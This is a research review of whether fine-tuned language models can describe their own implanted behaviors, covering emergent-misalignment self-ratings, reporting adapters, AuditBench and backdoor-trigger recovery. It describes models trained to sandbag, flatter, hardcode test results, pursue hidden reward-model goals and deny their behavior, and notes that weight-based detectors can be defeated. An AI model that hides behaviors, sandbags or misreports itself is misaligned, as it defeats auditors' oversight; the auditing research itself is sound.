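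Across 15 models, self-ratings and harmful behavior had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is less impressive than it looks because the set mixes original, harmful and realigned models. Any measure that rose after the harmful training and fell after realignment would produce a high correlation.

The models trained on code gave weaker and less coherent results. They often answered with code or something else that didn't fit the question, and on a questionnaire about moral values their answers sometimes shifted in the opposite direction from their self-descriptions. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that the code models became less misaligned than the trivia models, which would leave them with less misalignment to report.

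A later study, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), makes that explanation look incomplete. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material. They then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They measured harmful behavior as the share of prompts for which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

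| Training material | Prompts with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |

The model trained on security advice was the most harmful by this measure, yet it always identified with the aligned system, so weak misalignment can't explain the result. The self-ratings of the last three models rose from 0.04 before training to between 0.28 and 0.41, so their self-descriptions had changed somewhat. But an auditor who relied on the two descriptions would still have passed all three models.

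### Knowledge, character or a prominent concept

A fine-tuned model that correctly says it takes risks or causes harm may have information about its own disposition. It may also have taken on the character of someone who says such things, or training may have made a concept like "risk" so prominent that it appears in whatever the model says.

According to the character explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining. If fine-tuning then rewards bad medical advice, the model may come to play a malicious assistant, which will describe itself as malicious when asked. Weckauff and colleagues point out that this self-description requires no access to internal states. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that their models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection.

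Another test by Weckauff and colleagues fits this explanation well. They showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. The model trained on risky financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was highly harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was highly harmful. Both models seem to have chosen whichever answer matched their self-image, even when they had written the other one.

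Examples of behavior can change how a model describes itself, and training on a self-description can also change what the model does. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models to identify with one thing, such as their weights or their goal, using data that contained no preferences, intentions or actions. Each version was 8 to 52 percentage points more likely than the original model to reject an operation that would end the thing it identified with.

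The character explanation is harder to apply to the models that gave harmful legal and security advice while identifying as aligned. It has to allow that training can change what a character does and leave most of its self-description intact. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, provide independent evidence that behavior and self-description can change separately. They found that some changes to the activations of ordinary open models altered only how much risk the models said they took, while others altered only how much they took.

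Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is closer to the idea of a prominent concept. They suggest that a model already represents general concepts such as risk, and that fine-tuning on gambles pushes its activations toward that concept whatever the subject. This makes the model choose gambles and also makes it likelier to answer "risk" to "risk or safety?" On this account, the choices and the description have a common cause, but the model need not represent itself as a risk-taker. A version of the generic-subject control could help test this. If fine-tuning changes the answer to "Which is better, risk or safety?" as much as it changes the answer to "Which do you prefer?", the model's description of itself is little evidence that it represents itself as a risk-taker.

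### What random weights rule out

The results of Plunkett and colleagues' experiment are hard to explain with one prominent concept. The same model learned different weights for 100 characters, and no single push toward "size" or "noise" could make it report a dislike of large condos for one character and the right weights for all the others. A general character such as "malicious assistant" doesn't specify the weights either. The models couldn't have used common sense to guess the weights, which were random, or inferred them from their earlier choices, which were made in separate conversations.

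The design does not rule out that fine-tuning stored a description of the preference along with the preference itself. Singh and colleagues note that a model could retrieve that description without monitoring how it makes any particular decision. Plunkett and colleagues agree that training may have had this side effect and say they did not test for introspection. The use of fictional characters makes this more plausible, because the model may have learned that Macbeth dislikes large condos the same way it learns other facts about Macbeth.

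Using random weights doesn't prevent an outsider with the right data from estimating them. Singh and colleagues point out that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate its weights, as the researchers did. Someone with only the 50 training choices for a character could fit the same regression and should recover the intended weights fairly well. The model has an advantage only over an observer who has seen neither its choices nor its training data.

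A more demanding test would focus on cases where training did not produce the intended weight. In the invented example, the researchers intended a weight of −80 for size, but the model's choices implied −60. If the model's reports followed such deviations, they would reflect its actual disposition more closely than its training examples do. The test would still have to account for common sense, because a model might also report −60 by averaging the weight implied by its examples with an ordinary preference for more space.

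## Adapters that make fine-tuned models report what they learned

Fine-tuned models describe their new habits unreliably when nobody has trained them to do so. A developer could teach a model the right description of itself, but the model might then repeat it no matter how it behaved. Researchers have instead trained a single reporting adapter on many fine-tuned models at once:

1. Make many copies of one model and fine-tune each copy on a different, known behavior. One copy might add errors when asked to fix spelling, and another might mention tidal pools in every answer.
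2. Write a first-person description of each copy's behavior.
3. Attach the same LoRA adapter to each copy in turn, ask about its behavior, and adjust only the adapter until every copy gives its own description.
4. Attach the finished adapter to a new copy, with a behavior that was not in the training set, and ask again.

The third step minimizes

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

where M is the original model's weights, Δᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made to copy i, and A is the shared adapter. The combined model gives the correct description y a probability p when asked the question x, and E is the average over all copies and questions. Suppose the question is "What topic have you been trained on?" and the answer is "Harry Potter". If the model gives "Harry" a probability of 20% and then "Potter" 90%, the loss is −ln(0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 1.71. It approaches zero as the model becomes certain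 of the right answer.

This design controls well for general knowledge about AI. Every new copy gets the same adapter and the same question, so if the copies consistently give different answers, the difference must come from Δᵢ.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced the method as Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 copies of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100. An AI judge scored from 1 to 5 how close each reported topic was to the real one.

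With the adapter, copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76, even though the question didn't include the secret code. Without the adapter, they averaged 1.21. The adapter worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character, a kind of trigger not used in its training. An outside model that guessed the topic from a copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored only 1.38. When those questions included the code, the outside model did about as well as the adapter, so the adapter outperformed only an observer who didn't know the code.

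In a second test, each copy learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce a headline that none of the stories contained. This also worked, but an adapter trained on one task was almost useless for the other:

| Adapter on Qwen3-4B | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
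| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Neither adapter had learned a general ability to report what fine-tuning had changed. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five models.

### Introspection Adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to fix the lack of generalization with larger models and more varied behaviors. They fine-tuned 682 copies, in most experiments of Llama 3.3 70B:

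| Category | Copies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
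| Obscured harmful behavior | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, in some copies alongside harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only with a password |

They also tried to remove shortcuts. For the heuristics, for example, they rewrote the training answers so that none stated the rule the copy was learning.

An adapter trained only on correct descriptions often invents behaviors, so Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage. They kept 10% of the behaviors out of the first stage, then had the adapter describe copies of the model fine-tuned to have those behaviors. An AI judge scored each description from 1 to 10. For a copy that underperforms on number theory, "I sandbag on math problems" scores 7, a generic claim such as "I try to be helpful" scores 3 or 4, and an unrelated behavior scores 1 or 2.

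They then paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with others that scored at least two points lower, and added pairs that each contained the true description and one from an unrelated copy. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better description in each pair relative to the worse one. This stage made correct reports more frequent for both familiar and new kinds of behavior.

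### Results on AuditBench

The main test used models that other researchers had built. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted each of 14 behaviors, such as flattery and opposition to AI regulation, in four ways, producing 56 models. They also trained these models not to admit the behavior when asked. An AI agent investigates each model by talking to it, usually with one additional tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeds if any guess is right.

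The agent succeeded in 59% of runs when it used the reporting adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads or changes activations. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that has another model write many text openings, which the tested model then continues outside the chat format. Their second-best tool reached 53.2%, so Shenoy and colleagues may have left the best one out of their comparison. If the two sets of results are comparable, the adapter's lead is about one point.

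The agent doesn't need any special tool for some of these models. Flattery, for example, shows up in ordinary conversation, and the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone. The 59% therefore measures how useful the adapter is to an investigator, not how often a model describes itself correctly.

Shenoy and colleagues also asked the models directly. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their behavior correctly at least once. However, a model could count as a success after many wrong answers, and an auditor wouldn't know which answer to believe.

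Half of the AuditBench models learned their behavior from documents about it, and the other half learned from examples. The models that learned from examples are a better test of self-knowledge, because the others could simply repeat a description they had read. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026), a later study of the smaller Qwen3-14B, allows a rough comparison. The improvements it reports imply that a standard adapter produced a correct description in about 17% to 18% of answers from the models that learned from examples. For the models that learned from documents, the figure was about 20% or 8%, depending on how they had learned to deny the behavior. The adapter therefore doesn't seem to depend on stored descriptions.

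### Behaviors without the goal behind them

One of Shenoy and colleagues' test models had learned 52 behaviors that all served the hidden goal of getting high scores from a reward model (a model that grades answers during training). Across 100 general questions, the test model reported 16 of the behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never mentioned the goal. One of the 16 was a behavior that it had picked up by generalizing from the others.

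The adapter had trained on copies with a single main behavior to report, so 16 is more than one might expect. But the training descriptions were about behaviors, and the adapter may have learned to report only behaviors. An auditor would find the goal more useful than the list, because it would help predict what the model does in untested situations.

The adapter had a similar partial success with nine models that a disguised fine-tuning attack had taught to comply with harmful requests. Another AI model condensed their reports into five guesses. With five runs per model, the guesses included the loss of refusals in 57.8% of runs, and in at least one run for seven of the nine models. The reports never described how the attack was disguised.

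### Size, variety and older behaviors

Larger models benefited more from the adapter. On new behaviors from the training categories, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, so the larger models weren't already better at describing themselves.

More varied training helped most with behaviors similar to those in the training set. For Qwen3-14B:

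| Categories in training | Correct descriptions of similar behaviors | Correct descriptions on AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20.5% | 1.9% |
| Five | – | 10.0% |
| Seven | 64.4% | No further improvement |

Having many copies within each category mattered less. In Llama 3.3 70B, an adapter trained on 40% of the behaviors did as well on AuditBench as one trained on all of them.

The method trains the adapter to describe how a model has changed from an original, which limits its use for auditing because a developer may also want to know about the original. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as the original models. One always gave positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the other faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. Neither reported its behavior without an adapter.

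When fine-tuning introduced these behaviors after adapter training, the models reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the original model already had the behaviors before adapter training, the rates were only 8% and 10%. Even these lower rates are surprising, because every copy of the model used to train the adapter had the behavior, and the adapter never learned to mention it.

### False reports

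Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that false reports are common. When they attached the adapter to a model without an implanted behavior, the model often reported one from the training set. In one of the successful investigations of the disguised attack, the first of the five guesses was a frequent false report, that the model downplayed medical emergencies, and the second was correct.

They also tested two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag. With the adapter, these models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that didn't sandbag. Even a weak signal is interesting here, because ten earlier detection methods had not reliably identified the two models. But if one model in 20 sandbags, a single claim would raise the probability that a given model does so from 5% to only about 10%. The details were also mostly wrong,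 and many answers described the password arrangement from the adapter's own training set.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the published adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behavior and one without. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers was right. The average hit rate was 39%, and 59% of all answers described a distinctive behavior that was not the target. (Their own alternative trains a separate adapter for each model.)

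The adapter scored 100% on a model that inserted French phrases into English answers and on one that formatted answers as a computer terminal session, but 0% on one that switched to French entirely. From the default settings in the published training code, Kutsyk and Zieliński inferred that the adapter had probably been trained on the data behind both perfect scores, though they could not confirm this. If so, the adapter may have memorized those two behaviors.

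Memorization is a wider problem for this kind of training. Boëlle and colleagues found that a standard adapter had nearly memorized its 520 training models after 300 steps, and that its AuditBench results then got slightly worse. They created extra training examples by blending pairs of models:

θ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ

Here θᵢ and θⱼ are the weights of two fine-tuned models, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The adapter learned to report both behaviors for each blend. This raised the share of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 points, from about 15% to 20%. In the hardest of the four groups, the gain was less than half a point.

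The training categories also affect what an adapter tends to report. Adding the benign roleplay category lowered the average rate of correct reports for some harmful AuditBench behaviors from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. A report therefore seems to combine information from the fine-tuned model with what the adapter learned in training about how such models usually behave.

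### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

The descriptions used to train these adapters state what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, which may differ from what the model does. Some of the copies trained to have rare quirks never showed them in testing, yet the adapter still learned to report them. An adapter could therefore learn to describe the fine-tuning data instead of the resulting behavior.

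Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, avoided this problem by measuring the behavior first. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had made for their own purposes. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer might want to know about unintended side effects.

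They gave every model 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, such as fraud and privacy, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The shift in each category was

Δe = e(fine-tuned model) − e(original model)

where e is the average score. If the average rose from 1.30 to 1.50, for example, the shift would be +0.20. They counted shifts smaller than 0.08 as unchanged and shifts of 0.60 or more as substantial. The adapter then learned to answer questions such as "How did your safety behavior change for fraud and social engineering?"

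Yoshida and colleagues also changed the adapter's design. For a layer with input z, a standard adapter produces

h = W₀z + Δh + BAz

where W₀z is the original layer's output, Δh is the change from fine-tuning, and A and B are the adapter's two thin matrices. The adapter's own term, BAz, doesn't use Δh from that layer directly. Their delta-aware adapter takes the original output and the fine-tuning change as separate inputs:

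h = W₀z + B[A₁ norm(W₀z); A₂ norm(Δh)]

The semicolon joins two lists of numbers, and "norm" puts each on a standard scale.

They trained on nine categories and kept four for testing, along with some of the models. These are the percentages of correct answers about whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither:

| Test | No adapter | Always the most common answer | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
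|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, Qwen | 12.9 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| New models, Gemma | 29.4 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| New categories, Qwen | 26.7 | 43.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| New categories, Gemma | 23.2 | 45.0 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Both new, Qwen | 22.3 | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Both new, Gemma | 31.8 | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Both adapters did much better, but the standard one was clearly better than always giving the most common answer only for new Qwen models and for new categories. The result for new categories is less impressive because the adapter had already learned how those same models changed in nine other categories, and a model that became riskier in most of those probably became riskier in the rest.

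The hardest test, with new models and new categories, is the closest to a real audit. On this test, the delta-aware adapter scored 8 points higher on Qwen than a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but only 1 point higher on Gemma. Its F1 score on Gemma, averaged over the three possible answers, was 26.3%, barely above the baseline's 22.5%.

Noisy labels may have lowered these scores. One test category had only 20 prompts, so changing one answer from harmless to fully harmful would move the average by 0.20, more than twice the threshold for a shift.

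Yoshida and colleagues also trained the adapters to write reports of 200 to 300 words about what had changed. In all six tests, the delta-aware adapter's reports scored higher than the standard adapter's, and both scored higher than reports written without an adapter. The same AI model wrote the reference reports and judged the results.

### What the small adapters suggest

A reporting adapter can be very small. On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on every layer. Even adding one fixed vector at layer 20 multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38. The resulting rate was probably still low, since the rate without an adapter was below 10% in the scaling tests. But a fixed vector cannot contain descriptions of hundreds of different behaviors.

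Shenoy and colleagues conclude that adapters mostly bring out an ability the model already has. In a model that had learned to add safety warnings to every sentence, they looked for information about this behavior by translating the activations at each layer into the words those activations made most likely. Even without the adapter, words about hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers, then faded before the final layers. With the adapter, these words lasted long enough to affect the answer.

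This is good evidence that the relevant information was already in the model, but the prominent-concept explanation also fits, since the adapter may only have helped the model express an already prominent idea of protective gear. Goel and colleagues similarly suggest that topics were easier to report than secret codes because a model can name a topic by producing a version of its usual behavior. Prominence is a less convincing explanation for reports that state a condition, such as making errors only when correcting spelling.

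Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense. An outsider with the fine-tuning examples could again describe most of the behaviors. An outsider with access to the activations can also do well, since Yoshida and colleagues' probe beat the standard adapter in three of the six tests. The adapter is most useful to an auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data.

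Researchers could test whether the fine-tuned model has an advantage over other models given its weight changes. Boëlle and colleagues describe LoRAcles, a method that feeds such changes into a language model trained to describe them. If a different model given the changes did as well as the fine-tuned model does with a reporting adapter, the adapter's success would not be evidence of privileged access.

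## Reporting backdoors and hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might answer in French whenever a prompt contains a rare marker, and otherwise behave like any other assistant. An auditor who suspects a backdoor could ask the model whether it ever behaves unusually, what it does then, and what triggers it.

Models have done best at naming the behavior and worst at naming the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues studied a fine-tuning attack that disguised harmful requests by encrypting them with a cipher, and no report mentioned the cipher. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that even correct reports of a behavior often included an invented trigger, such as "when the user greets me in Spanish".

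### Why the trigger is hardest to name

A model learns a backdoor from examples in which the trigger comes before the behavior. To name the trigger, it has to work backward from the behavior, and language models are often bad at such reversals, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. A model that has learned "Ada Brandt composed *Marisol*" (an invented example) may fail to answer "Who composed *Marisol*?"

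The curse comes from next-token prediction, which runs only forward:

p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sentence about Ada Brandt trains the model to predict "Marisol" after her name. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, this does not directly train the model to predict her name after "Marisol". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero.

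Some training methods do produce reversed recall. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that these methods work only if the model has to predict the first item. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. The prediction requirement fits the case of the missing cipher, whose name, Shenoy and colleagues point out, appeared only in users' messages, which the models did not learn to write.

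The models in Betley and colleagues' January 2025 study of behavioral self-awareness could not name their backdoor triggers after ordinary fine-tuning, according to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Additional training on reversed examples, which go from the response to the prompt, helped two large models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, name the triggers of simple backdoors.

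Shen and colleagues tested two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They explained what a backdoor is, asked each model to guess its own trigger, and scored the overlap between the true trigger s and the model's best guess s′:

score = |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|

A guess that adds one wrong word to a one-word trigger scores 0.5. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored 0 even with 200 guesses per question. Reversed examples raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.04.

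Reinforcement learning worked much better. Shen and colleagues had the models propose triggers, tested each one, and rewarded those that set off the behavior. Scores on five backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 with five guesses. This resembles a search more than a self-report, since the model learns from feedback which guesses work. One model also found phrases that produced the bad behavior but were not the implanted trigger. Still, blind guessing would be very unlikely to find one of the triggers, "brutally Scottish", so the earlier training had probably left some usable trace of it in the weights.

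The reversal curse may not be the only obstacle. Even when Goel and colleagues trained adapters specifically to name the secret codes, which had only three digits, the adapters did no better than random guessing. The researchers compare the task to reading a computer program that prints "yes" for one password but stores only a scrambled version of it. Anyone can see what the program might print, but the password is very hard to recover. A model may similarly be able to recognize a trigger without being able to produce it, though the researchers acknowledge that this is partly speculation.

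### When the question does not contain the trigger

A general question about the model's behavior doesn't contain the trigger, so the learned behavior may be inactive while the model answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, for example, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a GPT-4o model whose fine-tuning data included harmful recipes, all for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. They measured behavior, not self-reports, but a question like "Do you have any unusual habits?" doesn't mention fish either, so it may also fail to activate the behavior.

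Wang and colleagues tested self-reports with a version of the lottery task in which Gemma 3 12B learned to take risks only when a trigger was present. The model made the right choice on almost all new examples, but when they asked whether it had a backdoor, it was less accurate than the original model. Their account of models that always gamble may explain this. In those models, fine-tuning pushes activations toward risk whatever the prompt, so the push is also present when the model describes itself. The failure is not universal, since Betley and colleagues had better results on the backdoor task.

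Two other results are relevant to this explanation. When Goel and colleagues put the secret code before their question about the hidden topic, the models' answers came closer to the topic. But the code also makes a model talk about its topic, so the models may not have been describing themselves. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested four Gemma models without a reporting adapter. The one that described its behavior most often, on 39% of questions, also showed signs of that behavior when the trigger was absent. However, an active behavior is not enough for a model to report it, since a Qwen model never correctly reported its learned behavior even though its activations showed traces of it on ordinary prompts.

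### The Stabilized Adapter for self-Report

In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński introduced the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), designed to keep the hidden behavior active while the model describes itself. Unlike the Introspection Adapter, SAR requires a new adapter for each audited model, trained with that model and its fine-tuning data.

The researchers first run the model on up to 500 prompts from its fine-tuning data and an equal number of ordinary prompts. They record the activations at the end of each prompt, before the answer begins, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a behavior direction, v. They then train the adapter to minimize

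L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S

The three terms do different jobs:

- **Language.** L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It trains the model to continue generic openings such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that", which name no behavior or trigger.
- **Alignment.** L_A is the average over several layers of max(0, η − cos(h, v)), where h is the model's activation as it writes its report. The cosine is 1 when h and v point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. With the target η at 0.2, a cosine of 0.05 costs 0.15, and anything above 0.2 costs nothing.
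- **Stabilization.** L_S is the average of max(0, τ − cos(h, s)). The direction s separates describing something in English from doing it, such as mentioning French from speaking it, and τ is a threshold set for each layer.

The weights λ_A and λ_S are 1 and 10. Kutsyk and Zieliński removed parts of the method one at a time on the model that switches to French:

| Version of SAR | Answers that correctly describe the behavior in English | Answers in French |
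|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16.6% | 7 of 500 |
| Without L_CE | 0% | 498 of 500 |
| Without L_A | 4.8% | 1 of 500 |
| Without L_S | 5.2% | 0 of 500 |
| With v rotated to a random direction | 0% | 0 of 500 |

These rates come from one fixed point in training and are lower than the main results, which use a checkpoint selected for each model.

The main comparison used the same eight versions of Qwen3-14B, and the same hit rate, as their test of the published Introspection Adapter:

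| Behavior | When it appears | Hit rate with the Introspection Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Answers entirely in French | After a rare marker | 0% |
| Inserts French phrases | When the prompt contains some French | 100% |
| Formats answers as a terminal session | When the prompt includes a personal aside | 100% |
| Phrases answers as requests for cooperation | In word-counting tasks | Near 0% |
| Gives false answers | On trivia, and more widely under certain instructions | 8% |
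| Gives harmful advice | Mainly on fish and the sea | 37% |
| Brings up German nationalism and imperial history | Widely, after training only on city names | 33% |
| Nothing hidden (control) | – | 36% |

SAR averaged 66%, compared with 39% for the Introspection Adapter. Its scores ranged from 13% on German nationalism to 90% on the model that switches to French. On the control, a response counted as a hit if it mentioned a harmless tendency toward thorough answers. SAR scored 72% there, but the model scored 55% with no adapter. The control tests whether a method can detect a mild, real trait, not whether it can report that nothing is hidden.

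The Introspection Adapter's results also depended on technical details of the fine-tuning. When Kutsyk and Zieliński used a different LoRA configuration to teach a model to insert French phrases, the adapter's hit rate fell from 100% to 10%, while SAR stayed between 61% and 81% across configurations. On one version of the model that switches to French, attaching the Introspection Adapter lowered the score from 27% to 13%.

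SAR described a distinctive but wrong behavior in 29% of all answers, compared with 59% for the Introspection Adapter. Kutsyk and Zieliński say that SAR roughly halves such errors, but the reduction is a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 based on labels from six independent raters. SAR also has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the audited model's own fine-tuning data. An auditor with only the weights could use the Introspection Adapter but not SAR in its current form.

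### Whether SAR repeats its training data

Since SAR is built from the fine-tuning data, it might report what the data contain instead of what the model learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński's first reply is to follow one model as it learns to switch to French. They measure how well it has learned the backdoor with

m = (average French score with the trigger) − (average French score without it)

where each answer's score runs from 0 to 1. They saved the model at five points during fine-tuning and trained a SAR adapter for each:

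| Fine-tuning step | Backdoor learned (m) | SAR hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | At most 8% |
| 100 | 0.26 | At most 8% |
| 120 and later | At least 0.70 | Above 50% |

All five adapters used the same fine-tuning data, so the data alone cannot explain the jump. This is good evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned, though it comes from one behavior and one training run.

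SAR provides weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the researchers extract the behavior direction themselves and train the adapter to move the model toward it. Researchers can sometimes read information about the behavior directly from the activations, without asking the model. When Kutsyk and Zieliński translated activation changes into words, those from the model that gave harmful advice about fish yielded words related to poison and fish. SAR may therefore work by making a concept prominent enough for the model to mention.

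Their second reply is that SAR's reports go beyond the fine-tuning examples. The model trained on false trivia answers described a general habit, such as "I tend to say things that are not true", in 420 of 500 answers. This reply is less convincing, because anyone who read thousands of wrong trivia answers could guess the habit, and the independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the AI judge had classed as general. The German cities are a better test, because nothing in the data mentions nationalism. SAR produced only 13 general reports in 500 answers on that test, compared with 37 for the Introspection Adapter. A stronger test would be to have another language model read the same data and predict how the fine-tuned model behaves elsewhere.

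### When a model reports no backdoor

If a model says that it has no backdoor, an auditor can conclude very little. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before asking, r the chance that a model with a backdoor reports one, and f the chance that a model without one does so anyway. After a denial, the probability of a backdoor is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having a backdoor, and that models without one falsely report one 5% of the time. If models report only 20% of real backdoors, a denial lowers the probability from 10% to 8.6%. If they report 90%, it falls to 1.2%. But the auditor doesn't know the reporting rate for a backdoor that nobody has found, and the rate can differ completely between behaviors as similar as inserting French and switching to it. A denial is informative only if the same method has reliably found similar backdoors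 in models with similar fine-tuning.

Reporting adapters don't solve this problem, because they seldom deny anything when they fail. In the two cases where the Introspection Adapter did worst, at least 99% of its answers described a wrong behavior. SAR learns from openings such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that", which imply that there is something to report. The adapters' reports are more useful as leads to test than as evidence that a model has no hidden behavior. Vaugrante and colleagues add that a model capable of strategic deception might misreport a behavior it can detect in itself.

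Auditors can also look for triggers without relying on the model's answers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning changed a model's response to each token, then compares the result with harmless fine-tuned versions of the same original model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. An outsider can therefore find information about a trigger in the weights more easily than the model can report it, which is the opposite of privileged access. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was the word "deployment", without setting off the backdoor.

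These checks can also miss backdoors. Khilar found that an attacker who knew the weight-reading method could defeat it. Khilar also cites proofs that, for some kinds of network, a backdoor can be built directly into the weights so that no efficient auditor can detect it.

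## Training models to predict and assess themselves

Reporting adapters teach a model to describe what a particular fine-tuning changed. Researchers have also trained ordinary models on records of their own behavior to help them predict what they will answer, how often they will do something, or whether they will succeed. This training usually raises prediction scores, but scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge.

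### Reinforcement learning on prompt edits

Zeng and colleagues built a training method to go with their benchmark of nine kinds of question. It needs many prompt edits whose effect on the model is known. They produced these from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four used in the benchmark:

1. A second language model proposes an edit meant to change the trained model's answer, or one meant to leave it the same.
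2. The trained model answers both versions of the prompt several times.
3. If the edit has the intended effect, the researchers keep it and use the observed outcome as the correct answer. If not, the second model sees the result and revises the edit, and the researchers discard edits that never work.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reply in the required format earned 0.5 points, plus up to 1 point for accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, a correct reply therefore earned 1.5 points, a wrong one 0.5, and an unreadable one nothing.

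A model can earn much more reward under this scheme by learning to answer in the right format. In seven of twelve training runs with GPT-OSS-20B, the first recorded reply earned none because the model ran out of space before it finished reasoning. By the end, every run produced a readable answer.

To separate better answers from better formatting, Zeng and colleagues write the raw score as p × q, where p is the share of readable answers and q is the average score of those answers. In a hypothetical example, p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and q from 0.5 to 0.6, so the score rises from 0.30 to 0.54. The part due to better answers is the change in q times the average p, or 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The other 0.165 comes from formatting, so better answers account for 31% of the gain.

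These are the real results after training on all the question types together. Skill is again the improvement over a dummy predictor that ignores the prompt:

| Model | Overall skill, before and after | Share of raw gain due to better answers | Skill without the two free-text questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 → +0.092 | 45% | −0.10 → 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.080 → +0.127 | 38% | −0.03 → 0.00 |
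| Qwen3-8B | +0.108 → +0.120 | 88% | −0.01 → 0.00 |

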